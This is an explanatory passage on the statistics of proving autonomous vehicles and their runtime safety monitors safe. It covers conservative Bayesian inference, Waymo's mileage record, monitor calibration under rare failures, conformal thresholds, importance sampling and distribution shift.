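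Suppose a regulator tests 100 designs for 275 million miles each. Ten are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the other 90 are very slightly worse. About 9.7 of the ten safe designs pass, as do 5% of the others, or 4.5. A design that passes therefore has a 68% probability of being one of the safe ones, even though the test worked as intended.

### Starting from what an assessor can justify

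A Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Nobody knows enough about a new car to specify one in full, so statisticians often choose a convenient curve. This does little harm when there is plenty of data, but when the record contains no failures, the curve determines much of the answer.

The uniform prior is an odd choice, although it looks neutral. Because it treats every fatality rate between 0 and 1 per mile as equally probable, it implies 99% confidence, before any testing, that the car kills someone more than once every hundred miles. It happens to give the same 275 million miles as the classical test, to within one mile.

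Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less than a full prior distribution. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suppose that an assessor can justify only one main belief, a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, so anyone who holds the belief must be at least this confident.

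Write *x* for the unknown rate and *F* for the prior distribution. After *n* miles without a death, confidence that the rate is no higher than a bound *p* is

$$\Pr(x \le p \mid n) = \frac{\int_0^p (1-x)^n\,dF(x)}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,dF(x)}$$

The top line adds up the support for rates within the bound, and the bottom line adds up the support for all rates. If the bound is looser than the target (*p* > ε), three steps lead to the worst prior:

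1. A probability of θ lies somewhere between 0 and ε. The lower the rate, the better it explains a record without deaths, so confidence is lowest if all of this probability sits at ε.
2. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and *p* would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above *p*.
3. Of the rates above *p*, those closest to *p* explain the clean record best. The worst prior therefore puts the whole 1 − θ just above *p*, where it is hardest for the test to rule out.

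Only two possible rates remain, ε and (in the limit) *p*, which turns the integrals into a short formula for the lowest possible confidence *c*:

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Dividing *c* by 1 − *c* gives the odds in favour of the claim, which start at θ/(1 − θ) and grow by a factor of (1 − ε)/(1 − *p*) with every mile. Solving for the distance gives

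$$n = \frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}} \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a car whose makers aim to make it a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. They want to show with 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1) only that the car is as safe as human drivers.

If the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the target, the odds are 9 to 1, and the test only has to multiply them by 2.11. The natural logarithm of 2.11 is 0.747, and dividing it by *p* − ε gives 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold. The natural logarithm of 171 is 5.14, which gives 476 million miles.

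| Prior confidence in the target | Factor by which the odds must grow | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 1 | none |

### Where the 90% would come from

When the requirement drops from 275 million miles to 69 million, most of the confidence comes from the prior rather than the driving. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, so passing the test is only weak evidence that a car is safer. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor had good reason for the 90% prior confidence.

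Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation and from simple safety subsystems, such as one that only stops the car. These subsystems may not need machine learning, so engineers can check them with conventional methods. Historical evidence would also help by showing what proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

Littlewood and Strigini had already calculated how much confidence a developer's past successes can justify in its next project. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the development method, Laplace's rule of succession applies, and the developer needs eight successes in eight projects to justify 90% confidence that the next will succeed. For an autonomous car, a success would be an earlier design known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Showing that for one design by driving alone would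 take 27.5 billion miles. Strigini calls such strong prior claims "not commonly believable as of now".

The method may therefore be most useful for showing how much an argument depends on its assumptions. A company that asks for approval after 69 million miles has to state its 90% assumption openly, and a regulator can ask for the evidence behind it. Less extreme targets are also easier to support. For a vehicle on a closed industrial site, with a target of one failure per 10,000 miles and a claim of one per 1,000, the same 90% assumption reduces the required distance from about 3,000 miles to 830.

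The assessor's target also limits what a test can show. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the company wants to claim that it is two hundred times safer. The bound, which is the failure rate the company wants to claim, is now below the target, and the whole 90% might lie between the two. The prior probability of a rate below the bound could therefore be zero, and a good record can't raise a probability of zero. The lowest possible confidence in the company's claim stays at zero however far the car drives.

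The car could still meet the stricter bound, and if an assessor could justify even a 5% belief that it does, the test could strengthen that belief. For bounds just above the target, the required mileage is still very large because *p* − ε is in the denominator. For a bound 10% above the target, the method requires 69 billion miles, while the rule of three requires 25 billion.

A prior that is the most conservative for one purpose can be optimistic for another. After a billion miles without a death, the two-point prior gives an expected rate of about 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The most conservative prior for the *expected* rate, given the same 90% belief, puts the remaining 10% at a different point and gives 1.48. Zhao and colleagues warn that people who reuse a "conservative" prior without checking that it is conservative for their purpose will underestimate the risk.

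### What one death does to the calculation

The rule of three applies only when there have been no failures. If the car causes one death, the classical test needs about 4.74/*p* miles instead of 3/*p*, so the distance required to show human-level safety rises from 275 million miles to 435 million.

Under the conservative method, the increase is far larger. An assessor who started with 90% confidence needs 1.56 billion miles with one death on the record, compared with 69 million for a clean record. This is because a death moves the worst place for the 90% from the target rate to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. A death is hardest to explain if the car is almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues set this lowest rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for things like a tyre failing on a motorway.

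That floor is unrealistically low. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile would mean one death in about 300 years of all American traffic. With a floor of 10⁻¹¹, the distance required after one death falls to 711 million miles. The choice of floor made no difference while there were no deaths, but it can more than double the required distance after one, so a regulator should ask for it to be justified in advance.

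The gap is also wide for fleets with longer records. For a bound 20% below the human rate and a record with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 79 billion miles are needed with their method and 6.4 billion with a uniform prior. They defend the difference on grounds of public safety, which is a fair argument for caution in general but a weaker one for a number that depends this much on the floor.

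### Why fewer disengagements don't prove safety

Deaths are so rare that more common events are easier to study. One such event is a disengagement, when the human safety driver in a road test has to take over from the car. Companies testing in California have had to report disengagements. The rate has tended to fall as the technology has matured, which can lead people to extrapolate the trend.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data. These models predict future failures from the lengthening gaps between past ones, and the researchers improved the forecasts by correcting for earlier errors. They recommend using the results to plan tests, but not to decide whether a car is safe.

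The number of disengagements, when the driver takes over from the software, depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one misses real danger. Drivers also tend to relax as the car improves. Suppose the software creates 100 dangerous situations over a certain distance and the driver catches 95 of them. After an upgrade, it creates only 50 over the same distance, but the driver has come to trust it and catches 40. Disengagements have fallen from 95 to 40, while the dangerous situations nobody caught have risen from 5 to 10. A company can also lower its count by telling drivers to take over less often.

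A trend is also weak evidence about the latest version of the software. Even if most updates are improvements, any one of them can introduce a serious new fault, and the model's forecast won't change until the fault causes a failure. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes, arguing that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

Even if every fix works, progress slows down because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

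Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend to the reliability that aircraft need. Removing the first few bugs from one experimental program had cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

### When a million miles are not a million tests

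The rule of three treats every kilometre as an independent trial. But the twenty shuttles that cover 3 million kilometres in 500 days might meet thick fog on only 15 mornings. If the danger is that a particular morning's fog makes the detector fail on every shuttle at once, the record contains only 15 trials of that failure, and the total distance adds almost no evidence about it. Fifteen foggy mornings without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure probability of less than 18% per foggy morning.

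*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the conservative method to assessors who have some doubt that test outcomes are independent. The model's two unknowns are the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure follows another. If the second is higher, failures and successes both come in clusters.

The worst case is a system whose tests are all or nothing, so that it either fails every time or never. A long clean record is then worth no more than a single successful test. If the assessor gives a probability of φ to clustering, and φ is less than 1 − θ, the lowest confidence is approximately

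$$c \approx \frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta-\phi)\,e^{-pn} + \phi}$$

The last term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. For the car with 90% prior confidence, a 1% doubt about independence has the following effect:

| Miles without a death | Confidence, miles independent | Confidence, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 500 million | 99.95% | 98.8% |
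| 10 billion | nearly 100% | 97% |
| 50 billion | nearly 100% | 28% |

As miles without a death accumulate, confidence rises at first and then falls sharply. In the worst case, a car that meets its safety target only just meets it, and would be expected to cause about five deaths in 50 billion miles. Having no deaths over that distance would be unlikely even for that car, so it becomes more likely that the tests were uninformative.

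In one example, 100,000 tests without failure give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.000047, if the tests are independent. Assigning a 0.35% prior probability to the tests being positively correlated raises that bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

Less extreme versions of the all-or-nothing case are realistic for a car, even though it's absurd to suppose that either every mile is fatal or none is. For example, the tests may all have been easy, or the software that checks the results may have missed the failures. More miles of the same kind don't remove either doubt, so someone has to show separately that the tests were varied and that a failure would have been noticed. Salako and Zhao also find that a few failures can eventually allow confidence to grow towards certainty, because a mixture of failures and successes shows that the tests aren't all or nothing. However,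 each failure also makes the required test much longer.

Some systems, such as the protection system of a nuclear reactor, are simple enough that they might contain no faults. For such a system, a clean record remains plausible however long it gets, so confidence rises towards a ceiling. With 70% prior confidence that the system is free of faults and a 1% doubt about independence, the ceiling is 98.6%.

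### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's figures for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta add up to 271 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March, so at the current pace the fleet would cover another 275 million miles in about 16 months. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock called driving such distances before release an "impossible proposition". Waymo's mileage doesn't contradict this, because most of these miles come from a service that was already carrying the public.

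Whether the record passes the RAND test depends on how many fatal crashes it contains. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so the table gives the result for several possible counts of fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, human driving over this distance would have led to about three deaths.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record (95%, classical), per 100 million miles |
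|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even a perfect record would fall just short of showing a rate below the human figure of 1.09. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's cars drive mainly in cities.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. If the human benchmark is right and crashes are independent, the classical calculation gives 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is below about 13% of the human rate. Waymo also reports 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, an 82% reduction.

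The same figures make a hundredfold improvement look doubtful. A car a hundred times safer than human drivers would have had 0.6 such crashes on average, and the probability of three or more would be about 2%. The target behind the 69 million miles is therefore questionable if it covers every crash. This may not be a fair test of the software, since Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and no software can stop a speeding driver from hitting a stationary car. An assessor could more easily justify 90% confidence in a target that covers only crashes the car causes, but would then have to count only those crashes.

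The results also apply only to the kind of driving that produced them. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts cite the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads and the rarity of catastrophic crashes as limitations. The total combines several years of software versions and five areas with different traffic, so the results are an average over all of them.

A prior based on verified software can also leave out other parts of the car. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

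## Can a monitor's confidence be calibrated when failures hardly ever happen?

Estimating a single failure rate for a whole fleet takes hundreds of millions of miles. Calibrating a monitor takes even more, because it outputs many different probabilities and engineers have to check each level separately. If a monitor gives a run a 0.999999 chance of ending safely, then by the rule of three, engineers need three million runs with that reading, all of them safe, to show that the true risk is no higher than one in a million.

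### Why the usual tests favour useless monitors

Suppose the shuttles make ten million runs, and ten end in a collision. One monitor always outputs 1, meaning the run is certain to be safe. A better monitor outputs 0.5 on 1,000 runs, which include all ten collisions, and 1 on the rest.

| Monitor | Collisions it warns of | Expected calibration error | Conservative calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
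| Always 1 | 0 of 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 on 1,000 runs, otherwise 1 | 10 of 10 | 0.000049 | 0 |

The useless monitor has the lower expected error because the better one reports too little confidence in the 990 flagged runs that ended well. The measure's size depends on the scale of the probabilities, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a known fault. A test of only 100,000 runs would favor the useless monitor even more. It would have a 90% chance of containing no collisions, in which case a monitor that always outputs 1 would get a perfect score on any measure of calibration.

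The conservative error ranks the two monitors correctly, but a single run can change it sharply. If one run with an output of 0.85 ends in a collision and no other run falls in that bin, the error jumps from 0 to 0.85. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training better-calibrated classifiers, leaves out a similar worst-bin measure because sparse bins and rare events make it unstable.

Rarity also distorts the probabilities during training. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that the rarer one class is in the training data, the more inflated a classifier's probabilities become.

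False alarms are easier to count than collisions, but measuring a low false-alarm rate still takes a long recording. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared monitors on 50 minutes of recorded driving, at false-alarm rates from one every two minutes to one every 30 seconds. Passengers might tolerate one false alarm an hour, but a 50-minute recording is too short to measure that rate.

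### One true alarm in a thousand

If one shuttle trip in 100,000 is heading for a collision, and a monitor raises the alarm on 99% of those trips and on 1% of the others, only about one alarm in a thousand is right. In general, if π is the share of dangerous trips, *r* the share of them that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate,

$$\Pr(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

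Catching the last 1% of dangers would barely change this result. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000, the same as the rate of danger. People tend to overlook this when a detector seems accurate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of this mistake in software that looks for structural damage.

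Test data can hide the problem because it usually contains far more failures than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed runs by AI agents. Between 97% and 99% of its alarms were right, but 87% of the test runs were failures. One setting catches 63% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of good runs. By the paper's calculation, 25% of the alarms at that setting would be right if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. If one run in 100,000 failed, the same formula implies that one alarm in 16,000 would be right.

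Engineers can remove many false alarms by ignoring brief ones. *LSRE* (2025) did this with a driving monitor and cut its false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames in half an hour of ordinary simulated driving. That still leaves about 18 seconds of false alarm, and waiting for an alarm to persist leaves less time to brake. Requiring two monitors to agree also helps. If two monitors like the shuttle's made errors independently, about 9% of their joint alarms would be correct. But monitors that share a camera in fog don't make independent errors.

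### Too few dangers to set a threshold

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold by ranking the scores of past dangerous runs. To guarantee that the alarm misses at most a fraction ε of dangers without sounding all the time, it needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1$$

dangerous examples, which is 99 for a limit of 1% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting about half as many again to keep false alarms low. If one run in 100,000 is dangerous, collecting even 99 examples takes about ten million runs. Verifying a finished alarm takes more: by the rule of three, it would have to catch about 300 dangerous runs in a row to show a miss rate below 1%.

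Many robot monitors avoid the problem by setting the threshold with only successful runs, which are plentiful. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) both use this approach. These monitors' guarantees limit false alarms but not misses, as with detectors of unfamiliar inputs. To limit misses, engineers need real failures or a good substitute.

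### Counting near misses

One substitute for rare crashes is a more frequent event that often comes before them. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) tested hard braking on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia, using braking data from cars navigating with Google's Android Auto and crash data from ten years of police reports. Eighteen times as many stretches had hard braking as had a crash. In both states, stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, after allowing for factors such as road type, lanes and ramps.

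But the link between hard braking and crashes was ten times stronger in Virginia than in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a stretch of road with twice as much hard braking had 17% more crashes in Virginia and only 1.4% more in California. Using one state's conversion to estimate crashes in the other would therefore give badly wrong numbers. The braking data came only from September 2025, so the study shows which roads are dangerous, but not whether a drop in hard braking leads to fewer crashes.

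*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures in general can rank situations by severity but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk, because many close encounters end safely. Near misses could therefore show that the shuttle is in more danger when its monitor outputs 0.99 than when it outputs 0.999, but they couldn't show that either number is right.

Precursors learned from human drivers may also be wrong for software. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that automated vehicles have a different mix of crash types from human drivers under every definition of a reportable crash it used. Li and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that a substitute event should share a cause with crashes as well as correlate with them. Hard braking could easily fail that test in an automated car, because a software update that made the car brake more gently would lower the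 number of hard-braking events even if the car then hit more people.

### Making failures happen in a simulator

A simulator can produce dangerous conditions far more often than they occur on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each simulated failure a weight. With *N* runs, the estimated probability of failure is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

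where *p* is the real probability of the conditions in a run and *q* is the probability with which the simulator chose them.

Suppose someone darts out in front of the shuttle at one crossing in 10,000. Engineers make this happen in 500 of 1,000 simulated crossings, and 50 of those end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one collision in 100,000 crossings. Ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 crossings to produce one collision.

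The hard part is choosing which conditions to exaggerate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose the disturbances at each moment based on the system's current state. They allowed each method 50,000 runs per estimate and compared the results with a reference value from ten million ordinary simulations. The table gives the average size of the error for each method, including an older one based on reinforcement learning.

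| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary simulation | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 94% | 9% |

The new method is clearly better than its rivals, which made the systems look safer than they were. On both aircraft problems, the older method's estimates of the probability of failure were 91% too low on average, making the aircraft look about ten times as safe as they were. Another method, tested on the pendulum, found falls in only one direction, although the pendulum could fall either way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and hardly varied between repeats, so running it again would not have revealed the mistake.

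The reference values came from the same simulators, so these errors don't include differences between the simulator and the real world. If people actually dart out in front of the shuttle at one crossing in 1,000, the engineers' estimate is ten times too low, and more simulation won't correct it. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) points out that nobody knows the real distribution of conditions exactly, and that the simulator's distribution can only be approximated.

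Finding failures is easier than estimating how often they happen. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that these methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary simulation found none. Engineers can fix such failures without knowing how likely they are.

### Extrapolating from close calls to crashes

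Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists might use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years. Traffic engineers apply it to time to collision, the number of seconds two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course. They fit a curve to the close calls and extend it to zero seconds, the point at which the vehicles crash.

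Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried this on five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, once with drivers that follow simple rules and once with drivers controlled by a neural network trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic.

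Counting the simulated crashes directly didn't give accurate crash rates. The learned drivers had no crashes at three of the junctions. At the fourth, a single crash in five simulated hours implied 1,752 crashes a year, but the real figure was 0.67. At the fifth, the count implied 47,304 a year, but the real figure was 2.67. The network's training data included plenty of close calls but hardly any crashes, so the network had little chance to learn how people crash.

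Extrapolating from close calls did much better. The researchers fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results, which gave a prediction within the 95% range for the real crash rate at all five junctions. Fitting one curve to the five hours pooled together gave a prediction within that range at three junctions. The rule-based drivers never gave a usable prediction, although earlier studies had succeeded with such drivers after tuning them to each junction.

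The method's estimates fell within the ranges for all five junctions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because three years of police records contain few crashes and the ranges are wide. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five ranges. The method deserves some credit for getting this close without any crash data, but it would need to be tested on many more junctions.

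The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If *h* is the time below which an encounter counts as a close call, the estimated share of close calls that end in a crash is

$$R = \left(1 + \frac{\xi h}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where σ describes the spread of the close calls and ξ how quickly the curve tails off. At the junction with the most real crashes, the pooled fit had *h* = 0.8 seconds, σ = 0.21 and ξ = −0.15, which makes *R* about one in 280. With ξ at −0.20 it would be one in 1,300, and with ξ at −0.25 one in 195,000. The separate fits for that junction's five simulated hours gave values of ξ from −0.26 to −0.14.

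When ξ is negative, the curve stops at a definite limit. At another junction, the pooled curve stopped at about 0.2 seconds, which implies that a crash is impossible, although police had recorded two there in three years.

### Paying for caution with false alarms

Engineers who can't measure a monitor's error can make the monitor more cautious than the data suggest. How much this costs depends on how few failures they have seen. Luo and colleagues proved that if an alarm relies only on how a run's score ranks among *T* past dangerous runs, and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε, it must give false alarms on at least

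$$1 - (1+T)\,\varepsilon$$

of safe runs. With 50 dangerous examples, a limit of 1% means false alarms on at least 49% of safe runs, and a limit of 0.1% means at least 95%.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how many false alarms a simulated robot arm could have before its monitor stopped saving time. When an alarm sounded, the robot stopped, reset and tried the task again. In the main example, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor that looked for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but usually well into the attempt. Acting on its alarms would have saved time overall only if fewer than 1.01% of successful attempts had triggered false alarms, and the actual rate was 7.25%. Even for a monitor that caught every failure immediately, the limit would have been only about 3%. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise total loss, five of eight combinations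 of monitor and response never raised an alarm in the test.

The tolerable false alarm rate falls along with the failure rate. If failures and false alarms did as much harm as before but only one attempt in 100,000 failed, the robot could tolerate less than one false alarm per million successful attempts. But the robot's failures only wasted time. The shuttle's alarm causes about a thousand unnecessary stops for each collision it prevents, which is worthwhile if a collision is more than a thousand times as bad as a stop. Most people would probably agree that it is, as long as the stops themselves are safe. If one unnecessary stop in a thousand causes a collision, the alarm causes about as many collisions as it prevents.

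### When a cautious analysis turns out too optimistic

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an assessor's attempt to be cautious about the operational record can fail if the record lists failures without their type. Their example is a car's safety monitor that either allows each planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous move.

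They use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence compatible with a few stated beliefs. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, the assessor can be 95% confident in a bound slightly above that target. Then the monitor fails once. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore 95% confidence depends on what the log contains and what else the assessor believes:

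| Log | Belief about the lowest possible failure rates | Further correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without types | Total can't be zero | about 10¹⁰ |
| Failures with types | Neither type can be rarer than 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹³ |
| Failures with types | Total can't be zero, but one type might be | no number is enough |

At ten decisions a second, 9 × 10¹¹ decisions would take one car about 2,900 years, and 10¹³ would take about 32,000.

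How far confidence drops after a failure depends on the worst case the method allows. The method compares a good monitor, under the assumptions that make the observed record least likely, with a bad monitor, under the assumptions that make it most likely. If failures aren't divided into types, each monitor has only a total failure rate. In the worst case, the good monitor's rate is exactly at the target and the bad monitor's is just above the bound, less than 1% higher. A single failure is then almost equally likely from either, so confidence barely drops and soon recovers.

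Now suppose the log shows that the failure was a missed danger. The worst case can now give the good monitor the same total failure rate but make almost all its failures needless interventions, with missed dangers at 10⁻¹⁵. The bad monitor's failures can be almost all missed dangers, at about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A missed danger is then about 110,000 times as likely from the bad monitor. Further correct decisions have to cancel that factor, but the two total rates differ by only 8.3 × 10⁻¹³, so each correct decision is very weak evidence. The number required is roughly

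$$\frac{\ln 110{,}000}{8.3 \times 10^{-13}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{13}$$

If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, the worst-case calculation assumes that it never does. A single miss then reduces confidence that the monitor is good to zero, and no number of later correct decisions can restore it. Whether a good monitor has a minimum miss rate above zero matters much more than the exact value of that minimum. Raising it a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², would only reduce 1.4 × 10¹³ to about 6 × 10¹².

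These worst cases are rather far-fetched. A monitor at the target would fail about 98 times on average in 9 × 10¹¹ decisions, so a record without failures makes both the good and the bad monitor in the comparison very implausible. An assessor who could justify some belief in much lower failure rates would regain confidence far sooner. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much testing a real monitor needs, but they show that a conservative method can't make up for details missing from the log.

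The simplest solution is to record the type of each failure. If that information is lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result. Two failures, for example, could be two missed dangers, two needless interventions or one of each. If there have been no failures, all the analyses give the same result.

### What would have happened without the intervention?

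To record the type of failure, somebody has to know what the monitor should have done. If it allowed a move, the data from the next few seconds usually show whether that was right. But if it intervened, it changed what happened next. When the shuttle brakes for a cyclist and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary.

After a monitor intervenes, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention from data recorded before it. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work that did this for automated cars on public roads and also modelled how other road users might have reacted. The result of the reconstruction depends on the model used. In an example log that Salako and Muhammad invented, the monitor intervenes three times, each with about 3.1 seconds left before contact, and the reconstruction classes the first two interventions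 as correct and the third as needless.

Such judgements matter a great deal when failures are rare. In the same example, with four failures in 50,000 decisions, if engineers mislabelled one decision in 10,000, they would add about five failures that never happened. Salako and Muhammad's calculations leave out this uncertainty.

A simulator can return to the moment before an intervention and try the alternatives. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this 128,340 times, restoring a robot to saved points in its attempts and then either letting it carry on or making it run a fixed recovery routine. Of 66 failed attempts in their main example, 14 had at least one saved point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. Adding the recovery routine as a second option raised the number that could probably have been rescued to 34. In the other 32, an alarm would have been correct at any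 saved point, but neither option would have rescued the attempt.

On the road, interventions also remove the evidence that engineers need most. If the shuttle stops whenever its confidence drops below 0.9, nobody can observe how often a reading of 0.8 would have ended in a collision. One way around this is to run the monitor in shadow mode, in which it produces readings but does not control the vehicle. Engineers can then compare every reading with what happened. However, somebody else, usually a human driver, has to deal with the danger, and when that driver intervenes, engineers again cannot observe whether there would have been a collision.

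### Guarantees that lapse when conditions change

A conformal guarantee assumes that future dangerous runs resemble the past ones used to set the threshold. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* gives a bound that shows what happens when they don't. With a chosen miss rate δ and *N* examples of failure,

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + TV$$

Here *TV* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for deciding when a computer can stop searching for a better solution.

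Suppose the shuttle's engineers set a threshold using 199 dangerous runs in clear weather, with a target miss rate of 1%. The bound on the actual miss rate is 1.5% as long as the weather stays clear. If a fifth of the dangerous runs in November happen in fog, the distance between the November runs and the original runs is at least 0.2, and the bound rises to at least 21.5%. On a morning when every run is in fog, the distance is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing, although the alarm may still work. The engineers can't easily measure the distance, because they would need data from dangerous runs in fog.

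Even a modest change from the conditions used for calibration can greatly affect a monitor's error rate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned one robot monitor to give false alarms on 5% of successful attempts, but its false alarm rate averaged 26.5% on tasks it had not met before. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour as other causes of such shifts, and notes the need to recalibrate over long deployments. The flight-test monitor of Feldman and colleagues kept to its chosen miss rate, but its test flights came from the same simulator as its calibration flights.

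Luo and colleagues argue that collecting new data after a shift is practical because most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. Their argument is reasonable for events like cars getting too close to each other, but not for a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs.

Adaptive methods instead adjust the threshold as results come in. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) draws on this line of research. A common rule changes the working miss rate after each dangerous run:

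$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon - m_t)$$

where ε is the target, γ the step size, and *m* is 1 if the alarm missed the danger and 0 if it caught it. With a target of 1%, each miss makes the alarm much more sensitive, and each catch relaxes it by a ninety-ninth as much. The average miss rate then approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

This rule restores an average over a long period but does not ensure protection on the first foggy morning, and the alarm must miss dangers before the rule can correct it. With a step size of 0.01, the proof guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after about 10,000 dangerous runs, which means a billion runs in total if one in 100,000 is dangerous. The rule works much better for false alarms, because nearly every run is safe and provides feedback. It could bring a false alarm rate of 26.5%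 back towards 5% within a few hundred runs, but making the alarm more sensitive, as a foggy road requires, would still depend on misses.

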